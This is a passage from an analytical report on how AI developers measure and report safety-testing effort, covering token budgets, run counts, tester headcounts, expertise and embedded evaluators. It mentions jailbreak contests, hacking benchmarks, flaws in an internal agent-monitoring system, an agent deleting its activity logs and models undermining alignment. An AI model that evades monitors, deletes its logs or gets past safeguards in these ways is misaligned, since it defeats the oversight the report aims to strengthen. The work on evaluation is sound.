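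The word "run" is ambiguous. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, at $40,000 for 21,730 rollouts. An independent reproduction cost a similar amount, $46,000, for 242 runs. That count is about 90 times smaller, apparently because a run there meant one agent's pass through a whole benchmark.

Most publications omit these figures. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 papers, model cards and leaderboards that reported results on the benchmarks they used. Of these, 69 percent omitted the token budget, and 56 percent omitted the number of attempts the model got at each task.

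### AISI's experiments with larger budgets

The paper's main purpose was to measure how much the budget changes the score. The team tested three successive models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. It ran all six with the same simple agent program on five benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro, TerminalBench (command-line tasks), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) and HealthBench (difficult medical conversations). Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback after every submission on how it had done and five without.

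Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. When an agent's history grew too long, the agent summarized it and continued from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the program stopped it if it kept submitting the same one. The team also used earlier AISI data on two hacking suites, which brought the number of models to 12. One suite has 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Agents had 50 million tokens per attempt on these tasks. The other suite, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and agents had up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

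| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, a budget 625 times the usual one made practically no difference, and all six models had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. McFadyen and colleagues also say that the automatic grader may have failed to recognise better answers. On TerminalBench, the gain was only 1.3 points because the largest budget was just 37 percent above the usual maximum. That is equivalent to about 9 points for every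 tenfold increase in budget.

The cyber results matter most for safety. AISI's July 2026 summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that about 8 percent of the capture-the-flag tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens for agents to solve them, and some required up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest capture-the-flag tasks every time with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and all six every time without the cap.

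A fixed token budget cuts off long tasks first. For each of 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled person would need. Doubling the human time multiplied the tokens by between 1.6 and 2. AISI's rule of thumb, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and billions for a week's work, implies much faster growth. If tokens doubled whenever human time doubled, and a one-minute task took 5,000 tokens, a 40-hour task would take only about 12 million. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) also found that tokens per success mostly grew more slowly than human time. The models' main limit on harder problems was their lower success rate.

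The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is advancing. AISI summarises a model's cyber ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the trend across the past year's models is about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every five months at the smaller budget, it would double about every three months at the larger one.

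The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one. In May the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, and only six took eight or more. AISI wrote then that, without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Unless the institute has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. A separate Lyptus Research study, using 291 tasks, also found a longer horizon with a larger token budget. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon in that study rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget went from 2 to 10 million tokens.

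### Reading a capability curve

AISI therefore wants evaluators to publish capability curves, which plot a model's score against the compute it was allowed to use. In a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown makes the same case and proposes that developers' safety frameworks account for realistic high spending.

Drawing a curve doesn't require a separate test at every budget. McFadyen's team recorded the token count at which each rollout first reached its best score. The height of the curve at 3 million tokens is the average of the rollouts' best scores, with a zero for any rollout that had not reached its best by then. A curve drawn this way can never fall, even if an agent later replaces a good answer with a bad one, as sometimes happened on HealthBench. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The choice of submission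 matters less for hacking, because a hacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked.

If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, a larger one would probably have produced a higher score. The reported score is then a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues check for this with the slope at the end of the curve,

(score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2),

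which gives the points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below 1 point as a plateau. A model that scores 40 percent at 5 million tokens and 43 percent at 10 million has a slope of about 10, so it is nowhere near one. By this test, all six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks and three of the five on The Last Ones.

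AISI is working to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as its compute grows. Below such a budget, a failure may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. A minimum set this way would be a better floor than a fixed number. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest budget models can use productively has grown over time, so a number written into a rule today would soon be too low. AISI still uses a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens for its long-running trend, so that old and new models are comparable, but says the cap understates what the models can do.

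A plateau still needs an explanation, because a limit on turns or badly managed memory can flatten a curve even when the model could do better. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models both levelled off, the oldest apparently because it could get no further and the newest because it had already completed most of the steps.

Training can flatten a curve too. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes training three small models under a fixed limit on answer length, which made them more accurate within the limit but reduced their gains beyond it. A developer that trained a model to work within the evaluators' usual budget could get a reassuringly flat curve, intentionally or not. METR points out that an agent may plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, so a curve taken from one long run may not match one built from separate runs at each budget. A bigger budget also can't make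 up for weak prompts or missing tools, which contribute to the elicitation gap.

### One long run or many short ones

The same tokens can pay for one long attempt or several short ones. As in the earlier example of the deleted activity logs, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries, each with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40 percent in ten independent attempts and 92 percent in fifty. For an attacker who can retry freely, these figures matter more than the 5 percent.

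The formula works for a single task but gives the wrong answer when applied to an average success rate across tasks. Suppose a model averages 5 percent over ten tasks because it solves one of them half the time and never solves the other nine. With ten tries at each, it will almost certainly solve the first task and none of the others, so the share of tasks solved rises to 10 percent, not the 40 percent the formula gives.

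McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the whole token budget with ten runs using a tenth of it each. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the share of questions solved from 42 to 61 percent, and it began to help at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the share rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, and splitting helped only near the 10-million-token cap, presumably because each run needs many tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

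HealthBench, where longer runs did not help, had the largest gain from splitting, from 50 to 78 percent. Some of that gain may be luck in the grading. A question counted as solved if any of the ten runs scored above 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the automatic grader typically differed from stronger graders by about 0.24. Because only the best of ten runs counts, these errors don't cancel out, though the paper argues that they do because they go in both directions. They distort the result less if the grader makes the same mistake every time it sees a question.

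The chance of at least one false pass grows with the number of tries by the same formula. On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader wrongly accepted about one in 2,000 incorrect answers. If those errors are independent, a question the model always gets wrong has a 0.5 percent chance of being marked correct at least once in ten tries, and a 39 percent chance in a thousand.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examines when splitting a token budget across independent sessions works better than one long agent run. It tests four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and rates the results on the Elo scale used for chess players, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If one batch has ten times as many independent answers as another, the odds are ten to one that the best answer overall is in the larger batch, so independent restarts gain exactly 400 points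 per tenfold increase in tokens. Long runs kept improving throughout, but their gains eventually fell below that rate, and from then on fresh sessions were the better use of tokens. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do therefore has to try both long runs and restarts.

### What ten thousand runs are worth

Repeated runs on one task tend to turn out alike, so each tells the evaluators less than a run on a new task would. Statisticians allow for this with the effective sample size,

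n / (1 + (m − 1) r),

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and r is the correlation between runs on the same task. At r = 1 every run of a task ends the same way, and at r = 0 two runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks.

If r = 0.5, 10,000 runs spread over 10 tasks (1,000 per task) are equivalent to about 20 independent runs, because the formula divides 10,000 by 500.5. Spread over 1,000 tasks (10 per task), they are equivalent to about 1,800, because the divisor is 5.5. Running the same 10 tasks more times would add almost nothing, because the effective number of runs never exceeds the number of tasks divided by r, which is 20 in this case.

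By the same formula, Birch's 20,000 rollouts on 400 tasks count as about 780 independent rollouts, while Alder's 200 rollouts on 200 tasks count as the full 200. This reduces Birch's lead from a hundredfold to about fourfold. If Birch had spread its 20,000 rollouts over 2,000 tasks, with ten on each, they would have counted as more than 3,600.

This correction applies to conclusions about tasks in general, such as how often a model can break into networks of a certain kind. If the question is how often the model deletes its logs in one particular environment, every rerun in that environment counts in full, so 3,000 rollouts could be the right number for catching a rare behaviour. How much evidence each rollout adds also depends on how likely it was to reveal the problem.

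Repeating a test often stops being useful early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that ends sampling once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 percent without affecting the scores. It requires more data when the success rate is below 1 percent, since a safety test may be run to find one rare success. With a 97 percent cut, a team using optstop would report 300 runs where another team reported 10,000 for the same score.

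### How totals grow without more evidence

The easiest way to inflate a run count is to add the surplus runs that optstop would have cut. A developer can add thousands by leaving a script running over the weekend. A table of runs per task reveals this. Applying optstop to the finished results does too, because it records where it would have stopped and why.

Saturated tests, which the model always passes, add to the run count just as easily. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap, so further runs at that budget would have taught the institute very little. A chart of success rates by task, alongside the previous model's results, would show which tasks are stuck at 100 percent. Tasks stuck at zero need a closer look because they may be too hard for the model or broken.

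Wordy output raises the token count without adding any tests. To check for this, readers can ask for a plot of capability against tokens used, with the tokens divided into reading, reasoning and writing. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, rose with spending. On BOTS v1, a defensive security benchmark, runs that spent more did not necessarily do better, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost. Tokens used past the point where performance levels off aren't always padding, because evaluators have to go past that point to find it. Once one set of runs has located it, there is little reason to run everything else at that length.

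An evaluation can use as much compute with poor tools as with good ones. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes how AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own tests and found refusals and tool faults among them. Reports should therefore give the share of runs that ended in a refusal, a tool error or a timeout. The configuration error that kept Birch's agents from saving files would appear in a log of these failures as the same message repeated thousands of times.

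A developer that reports its testing effort in dollars can use the list price its customers pay, which makes its spending look larger than it was. Raising that price would then increase its reported investment in safety even if it ran no more tests. The billing record lists the number of tokens and the price of each, so readers can distinguish a price rise from an increase in usage.

Training compute booked as safety work is harder to detect because the boundary between training and safety work is unclear. A program that searches for jailbreaks also produces examples for training the next model to resist them. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of future AI systems 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said the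 team never got close to that amount. One said that nobody had defined how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

The cluster's job log would help distinguish training from elicitation, because it can record which jobs changed a model's weights. Any job that changed the weights of the model bound for release was training, whichever budget it was charged to. Fine-tuning a separate copy to bring out its abilities is elicitation, and the log should also include the developer's later tests of that copy.

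### Test miles and disengagements

Regulators of driverless cars have tried counting both activity and failures. California used to require companies testing these cars to report disengagements annually. The California Code of Regulations defined a disengagement as the automation switching off because the technology failed or because the test driver had to take over for safety. Dividing miles driven by disengagements gave a simple figure for comparing companies.

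Companies could improve that figure by adding miles on quiet, familiar roads. They also had to judge which takeovers had been necessary for safety, so they could count fewer of them. A cautious driver who took over early made the company look worse, which gave it a reason to want less caution. An AI developer that published its number of dangerous incidents per thousand rollouts could improve its figure in the same two ways, by adding easy tasks and by interpreting "dangerous" narrowly.

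California has since dropped the disengagement report. Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* said the draft rules replaced it with reports on failures of the driving system. The final rules took the same approach. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new metrics. Companies have less discretion in identifying hard braking or an immobilised vehicle than in judging whether a takeover was necessary.

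California's new rules for autonomous vehicles still set a minimum mileage. Manufacturers must complete 50,000 test miles for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, with a safety driver and then the same distance without one. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, with evidence on at least 14 topics. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, adds that seven kinds of change require a modified permit, which brings further mileage requirements. A comparable rule for AI would require new rollouts when a developer changes the model or gives it new tools.

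A distance of 50,000 miles is fairly weak evidence of a car's reliability on its own. If the car covers it without a serious failure, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of miles) gives 95 percent confidence that such failures happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, that could still mean a serious failure every 17 months. The calculation also assumes that the test roads resemble the ones the car will later use.

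### What large budgets cost, and forecasting from small ones

The main objection to large budgets is their cost. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, and Birch's 20,000 rollouts about $200,000. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but a university group may not. Longer tests cost far more. On MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens, 20 times AISI's limit.

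Returns also diminish. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5 percent at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. If that pattern continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

Irregular suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. This figure is high at small budgets, where almost nothing works, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. That budget is sensible for avoiding waste but a poor stopping point for a safety test, because an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay well above the lowest cost per success.

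*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated evaluators who saved money by dropping the hardest tasks while models kept improving. Evaluators who relied on a weighted success rate noticed late, or never, that a model had crossed a danger threshold, while those who fitted a curve of success against task length, as METR does for its time horizons, noticed on time even with a much smaller budget. However, the simulated models followed such a curve, which favoured the second method.

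Several researchers would rather forecast the results of high-compute tests from low-compute ones. AISI is developing ways to do this. Cerruti argues in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* that a model that looks safe in a limited test may not be safe against an attacker with far more compute. The simplest forecast extends the capability curve to the amount of compute the attacker has. That works only while the curve keeps its shape, and a test that counted only complete successes on The Last Ones would have shown zero up to 30 million tokens. Counting the 32 steps separately gives the forecaster a trend to extend.

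Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present a more developed method for rare behaviours in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even when no such answer had appeared. They then put the estimates on a scale where the extremes should fall roughly on a straight line, fitted a line to the ten riskiest questions, and extended it to a larger number of questions. From 900 questions they forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, and the misuse tests covered only attackers who did not adapt. A developer that relies on such a forecast can check it by running a random sample of tasks at the full budget and publishing the prediction beside the result.

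## Counting testers and judging their expertise

An evaluation can use thousands of hours and billions of tokens on attacks that all rest on the same idea. Developers therefore also report how many people tested a model and what those people knew. A headcount is meant to show that the attacks were varied, because people with different backgrounds try different things. For example, a former fraud investigator may try tricks on a chatbot that might not occur to a chemist.

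Credentials are meant to show that testers can carry out a dangerous step or recognise one. If a model writes fluent instructions for growing a virus but gets one essential condition wrong, a layperson would probably report a dangerous answer, while a virologist would see that the instructions would fail. Birch's 24 testers could all be software engineers, in which case the company would have nobody able to make that judgement, despite the size of its team.

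### How developers describe their testers

In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI counted more than 9,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers and experts, or about 22 hours each. That average would be the same whether 400 people worked half a week each or 100 of them did nearly all the work. OpenAI gave more detail about one campaign, on planning violent attacks, which used 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement.

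Anthropic's 2026 cards for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 identify outside testers mainly by organisation. Readers can't tell from a company's name whether two or twenty of its staff tested the model.

Full-time equivalents are harder to misread than headcounts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 1,100 hours, however many people shared the work.

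### What the next tester adds

The formula for repeated runs of an agent also applies to a group of testers, where p is each tester's chance of finding a particular flaw. Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer fitted it to software usability tests in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993). Their average p was about 31 percent, so five testers would find 84 percent of the problems.

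Ways around a good safeguard are much harder to find. In February 2025 Anthropic put a later version of its constitutional classifiers online for a week and challenged the public to get through eight levels of forbidden questions. By Anthropic's count, 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

If four in every 339 testers are such people, a random team of five would have had a 6 percent chance of including at least one, and a team of 25 would have had a 26 percent chance. Reaching 95 percent would have taken about 250 people. Recruiting a large crowd is thus a way to find rare talent when nobody knows who has it. After the contest, the developer knows who those four are, and inviting them back should be far cheaper than recruiting another 339 strangers.

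The second crowd was larger than the first, but it also had an easier target, since the later version refused far fewer requests than the prototype. The size of the crowd may therefore not be why the second contest produced a universal jailbreak when the first did not.

New bugs also become harder to find as testing continues. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017). Within one programme, the chance of finding another bug fell so fast that higher rewards could hardly make up for it. Bug hunters had good reason to move to newly launched programmes, where easy bugs remained. A bounty that has been open for a year may therefore have many registered participants but very few people still looking.

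Counts of successful attacks also overstate how many distinct weaknesses testers found. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which participants sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Attacks that worked on one agent often worked on others, so the contest uncovered far fewer than 60,000 distinct weaknesses.

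A developer can estimate how close a group of testers is to running dry from the overlap between their reports. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

chance that the next valid report describes a new flaw ≈ flaws reported exactly once / all valid reports.

Suppose Birch receives 200 valid reports describing 60 flaws, and 30 of those flaws appear in only one report. The next report then has about a 15 percent chance of describing a new flaw, so adding testers is still worthwhile. If only five flaws had appeared just once, the chance would be 2.5 percent. The estimate depends on the next tester resembling the earlier ones. A low chance among Birch's software engineers would be a reason to stop hiring more of them, but a biologist might still find many new flaws quickly.

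### Degrees, track records and known answers

Degrees and years of experience are easy to verify. In some fields there is little else to judge testers by, since respectable biologists, for example, have no record of making weapons. But degrees and experience predict performance less well than one might hope. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai reviewed 62 comparisons of doctors' experience with the quality of their care in *Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (2005). Doctors with more years in practice did worse on every outcome in 32 of the comparisons, and better on every outcome in only one. Some of this may be due to how quality was measured, because researchers often judged doctors by recent guidelines that younger ones had learned at medical school.

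A doctorate also covers a much broader field than the step a tester has to judge. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting, Medeiros and colleagues gave expert virologists practical laboratory questions matched to their specialisms and let them use the internet, and the experts averaged 22 percent. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the score doesn't mean they were poor virologists, but a developer that wrote "reviewed by PhD virologists" beside such questions would be implying more expertise than the degree guarantees.

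A track record is closer to what a red team needs, because it consists of flaws the person has found. It works best for software and jailbreaks, where bounty programmes keep scores and many of the best attackers may have no relevant degree. Luck also affects results, so someone who broke one system in one contest will probably do less well in the next. Several finds against different targets are better evidence of skill. A team chosen entirely from past winners may also favour the same methods.

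The third way is to give testers a task with a known answer, such as 50 transcripts of which ten contain a working dangerous step, and count how many of the ten they catch and how many harmless ones they flag. This measures judgement directly, but somebody has to write the transcripts and keep them secret, and a person who reliably spots other people's attacks may be poor at inventing new ones. A developer would do well to use such tasks for the people who grade answers and track records for those who attack, and to use degrees only where it has neither.

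### Why access can matter more than skill

An expert who can only prompt the finished product tests the model and its safeguards together. If the safeguards block every request, the expert learns nothing about what the model could do for someone who got past them, but can find out by testing a version without safeguards. With access to the weights, evaluators can also fine-tune the model or examine its internal activity. They can use the company's internal records to check things that no prompt could reveal, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent its staff run.

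The stage of development at which testers examine a model matters too. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems that arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, stands to gain work from this conclusion, but the point about timing holds regardless, because even a highly skilled tester cannot prevent something that happened before the test began.

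A short visit can be productive if testers have the right access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents. Even a thousand experts using the public product for a year could not have examined that system. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this.

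Still, evaluators need enough time to use their access. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt a single attack to Fable 5's final safeguards, and an evaluator new to a company must first learn which records exist and whom to ask about them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

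### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with something like an employee's access. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access". The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, responded with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 signatories asked for access equal to that of highly privileged employees. This included the same data, tools and physical spaces as the staff who do comparable risk assessments, and private conversations with relevant staff.

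On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR such access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Assessment | People | Length | Main limit |
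|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | about 2.5 full-time | 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | narrow scope and pre-approved staff contacts |
| Transluce at OpenAI | number not announced | 6 weeks | no published results on internal-only models |

If Apollo's six people work full time, they will put in nearly four times as much labour as METR did, but labour is a poor measure of how much they will be able to see. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan to look for attempts by models to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, during training, evaluation and internal use. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), by December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the job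 as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, thought the limits might prevent a definitive result.

Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a serious handicap because the employee with the most worrying story may be the least willing to have management told. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) seems fair in concluding that OpenAI voluntarily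 chose credible partners but did not keep Altman's promise.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can stop publication

A skilled evaluator with excellent access may still write a lenient report if the next contract depends on it. Any account of testers should therefore report their independence separately. Under the minimum standard in the Forum's letter, evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier developers, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings.

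Neither METR nor Transluce took payment for the work in the table, though Anthropic gave METR free tokens and OpenAI will provide Transluce with computing, devices and desks. Refusing a fee removes one form of dependence, but the developer still controls access, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes this dependence on access a central objection, along with METR's small staff and its social ties to AI companies' employees, some of whom share its office building.

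METR's conduct since then is some evidence against the charge that it is docile. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also announced that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It is harder to know what METR would do if it thought the risk was high and expected to lose its access by publishing.

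Developers also choose their evaluators. OpenAI reviews and approves each Transluce employee who will work on site, and it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but a company that knows evaluators' opinions can also influence the results by choosing whom to work with, without pressuring anyone.

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may disclose whether those redactions affected its conclusions, and METR had a similar right at Anthropic. Such a disclosure warns readers that something is missing, but they still have to take the conclusion on trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Redaction isn't inevitable, even when evaluators have access to internal models.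 Four companies let METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

A developer can also narrow an assessment before there are any findings to redact. Midway through METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and the public knows about the check only because METR disclosed it.

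The broadest criticism, in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), covers the whole field. The essay traces money and staff moving between AI companies, charities funded by people who invest in those companies, and the evaluators the charities support. Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less, and asks how people would react to the same arrangement in the oil industry. The essay doesn't identify a finding that these ties changed, but its argument doesn't depend on one, because Bak-Coleman's point is that the public has reason for doubt before any particular report appears. A strict ban on such ties would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, because they learned about them at or near the companies.

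### Assurance levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels based on how much readers must still take on trust. AAL-1, which they called the peak of practice in January 2026, is a time-limited audit of one system that relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

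A level doesn't measure the size of the team. Fifty auditors who read only the documents a company hands them would still be near the bottom of the scale. METR's autumn assessment, which used internal data and about fifteen staff interviews, had several features of AAL-2, although a company that can withdraw a check midway keeps a good deal of control.

Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to disclose financial relationships, work on standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from industry. METR's assessment shows why cooling-off periods matter. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce and so have a stake in the demand for audits, but these proposals would restrict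 their own employers.

### Ways to pad the team

The easiest way to raise a headcount is to invite many people for a few minutes each. If Birch let 2,000 volunteers try its model for 15 minutes each, its headcount would rise from 24 to 2,024, but the testing time would grow by only 500 hours. The average would fall from 80 hours per tester to 1.2, and the median would be 15 minutes. Readers could detect this if Birch published the median and the share of hours worked by the busiest tenth of testers. Short sessions can also serve other purposes. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, about 2,200 people had 50 minutes each to attack eight language models, which introduced many of them to red teaming but left little time for difficult attacks.

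Evaluators can also pad their list of testers with eminent experts, such as a Nobel laureate who joined one video call. Listing each named expert's hours and tasks would show how much they contributed, particularly if the expert has to sign the entry. The number of findings per tester helps too, but a low number doesn't prove that testers were idle, because a careful search of a sound system finds nothing.

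Developers can inflate the number of testers by counting the same people more than once. If the same 25 contractors take part in four campaigns, adding up the campaign totals gives 100 testers. If each person keeps the same code in every campaign, an auditor can count individuals without learning their names.

Experts in the wrong field are harder to spot, because their credentials are genuine. Someone with a biology PhD might grow viruses or count seabirds. A developer should list each expert's specialism beside the tasks they judged, preferably with their score on tasks with known answers.

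To judge whether an evaluator is friendly to the developer, readers need to know who selected it, what it received from the developer in money or kind, which of its staff recently worked there or were negotiating to, and which requests for access the developer refused. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promised to report every access request, whether OpenAI approved it, and how a refusal affected its conclusions. It also helps to list the evidence the evaluator saw. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages missing from the public version of the developer's report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Without such details, four partners' logos on an announcement show only how many evaluators took part.

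Setting a minimum would make some of these problems worse. If a rule required 20 testers, Birch could drop four of its 24, and Alder could comply by asking 18 colleagues to spend an afternoon with the model. A rule requiring doctorates could exclude some of the people who are best at breaking safeguards.

### The case for keeping testers anonymous

Developers can reply that such disclosures put people at risk. Someone publicly known to hold working jailbreaks for biological questions is an obvious target for thieves, and others could follow a detailed account of the method. Evaluators have already been attacked. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive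 information, and nothing in its disclosure suggests that published names or methods helped them.

Most of the disclosures above don't need names. A table that lists each tester by code, with their hours, specialism and findings, exposes nearly all the padding. In a small team, a specialism can identify someone, since a company with eight testers may have only one virologist. Such a company can publish hours in broad bands and give the full table, with identities, to an auditor bound by confidentiality. A developer can withhold working attacks until it has fixed the flaw, and may have to withhold some permanently. Even then, it can publish the median number of hours its testers worked.

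## Measuring which threats were tested

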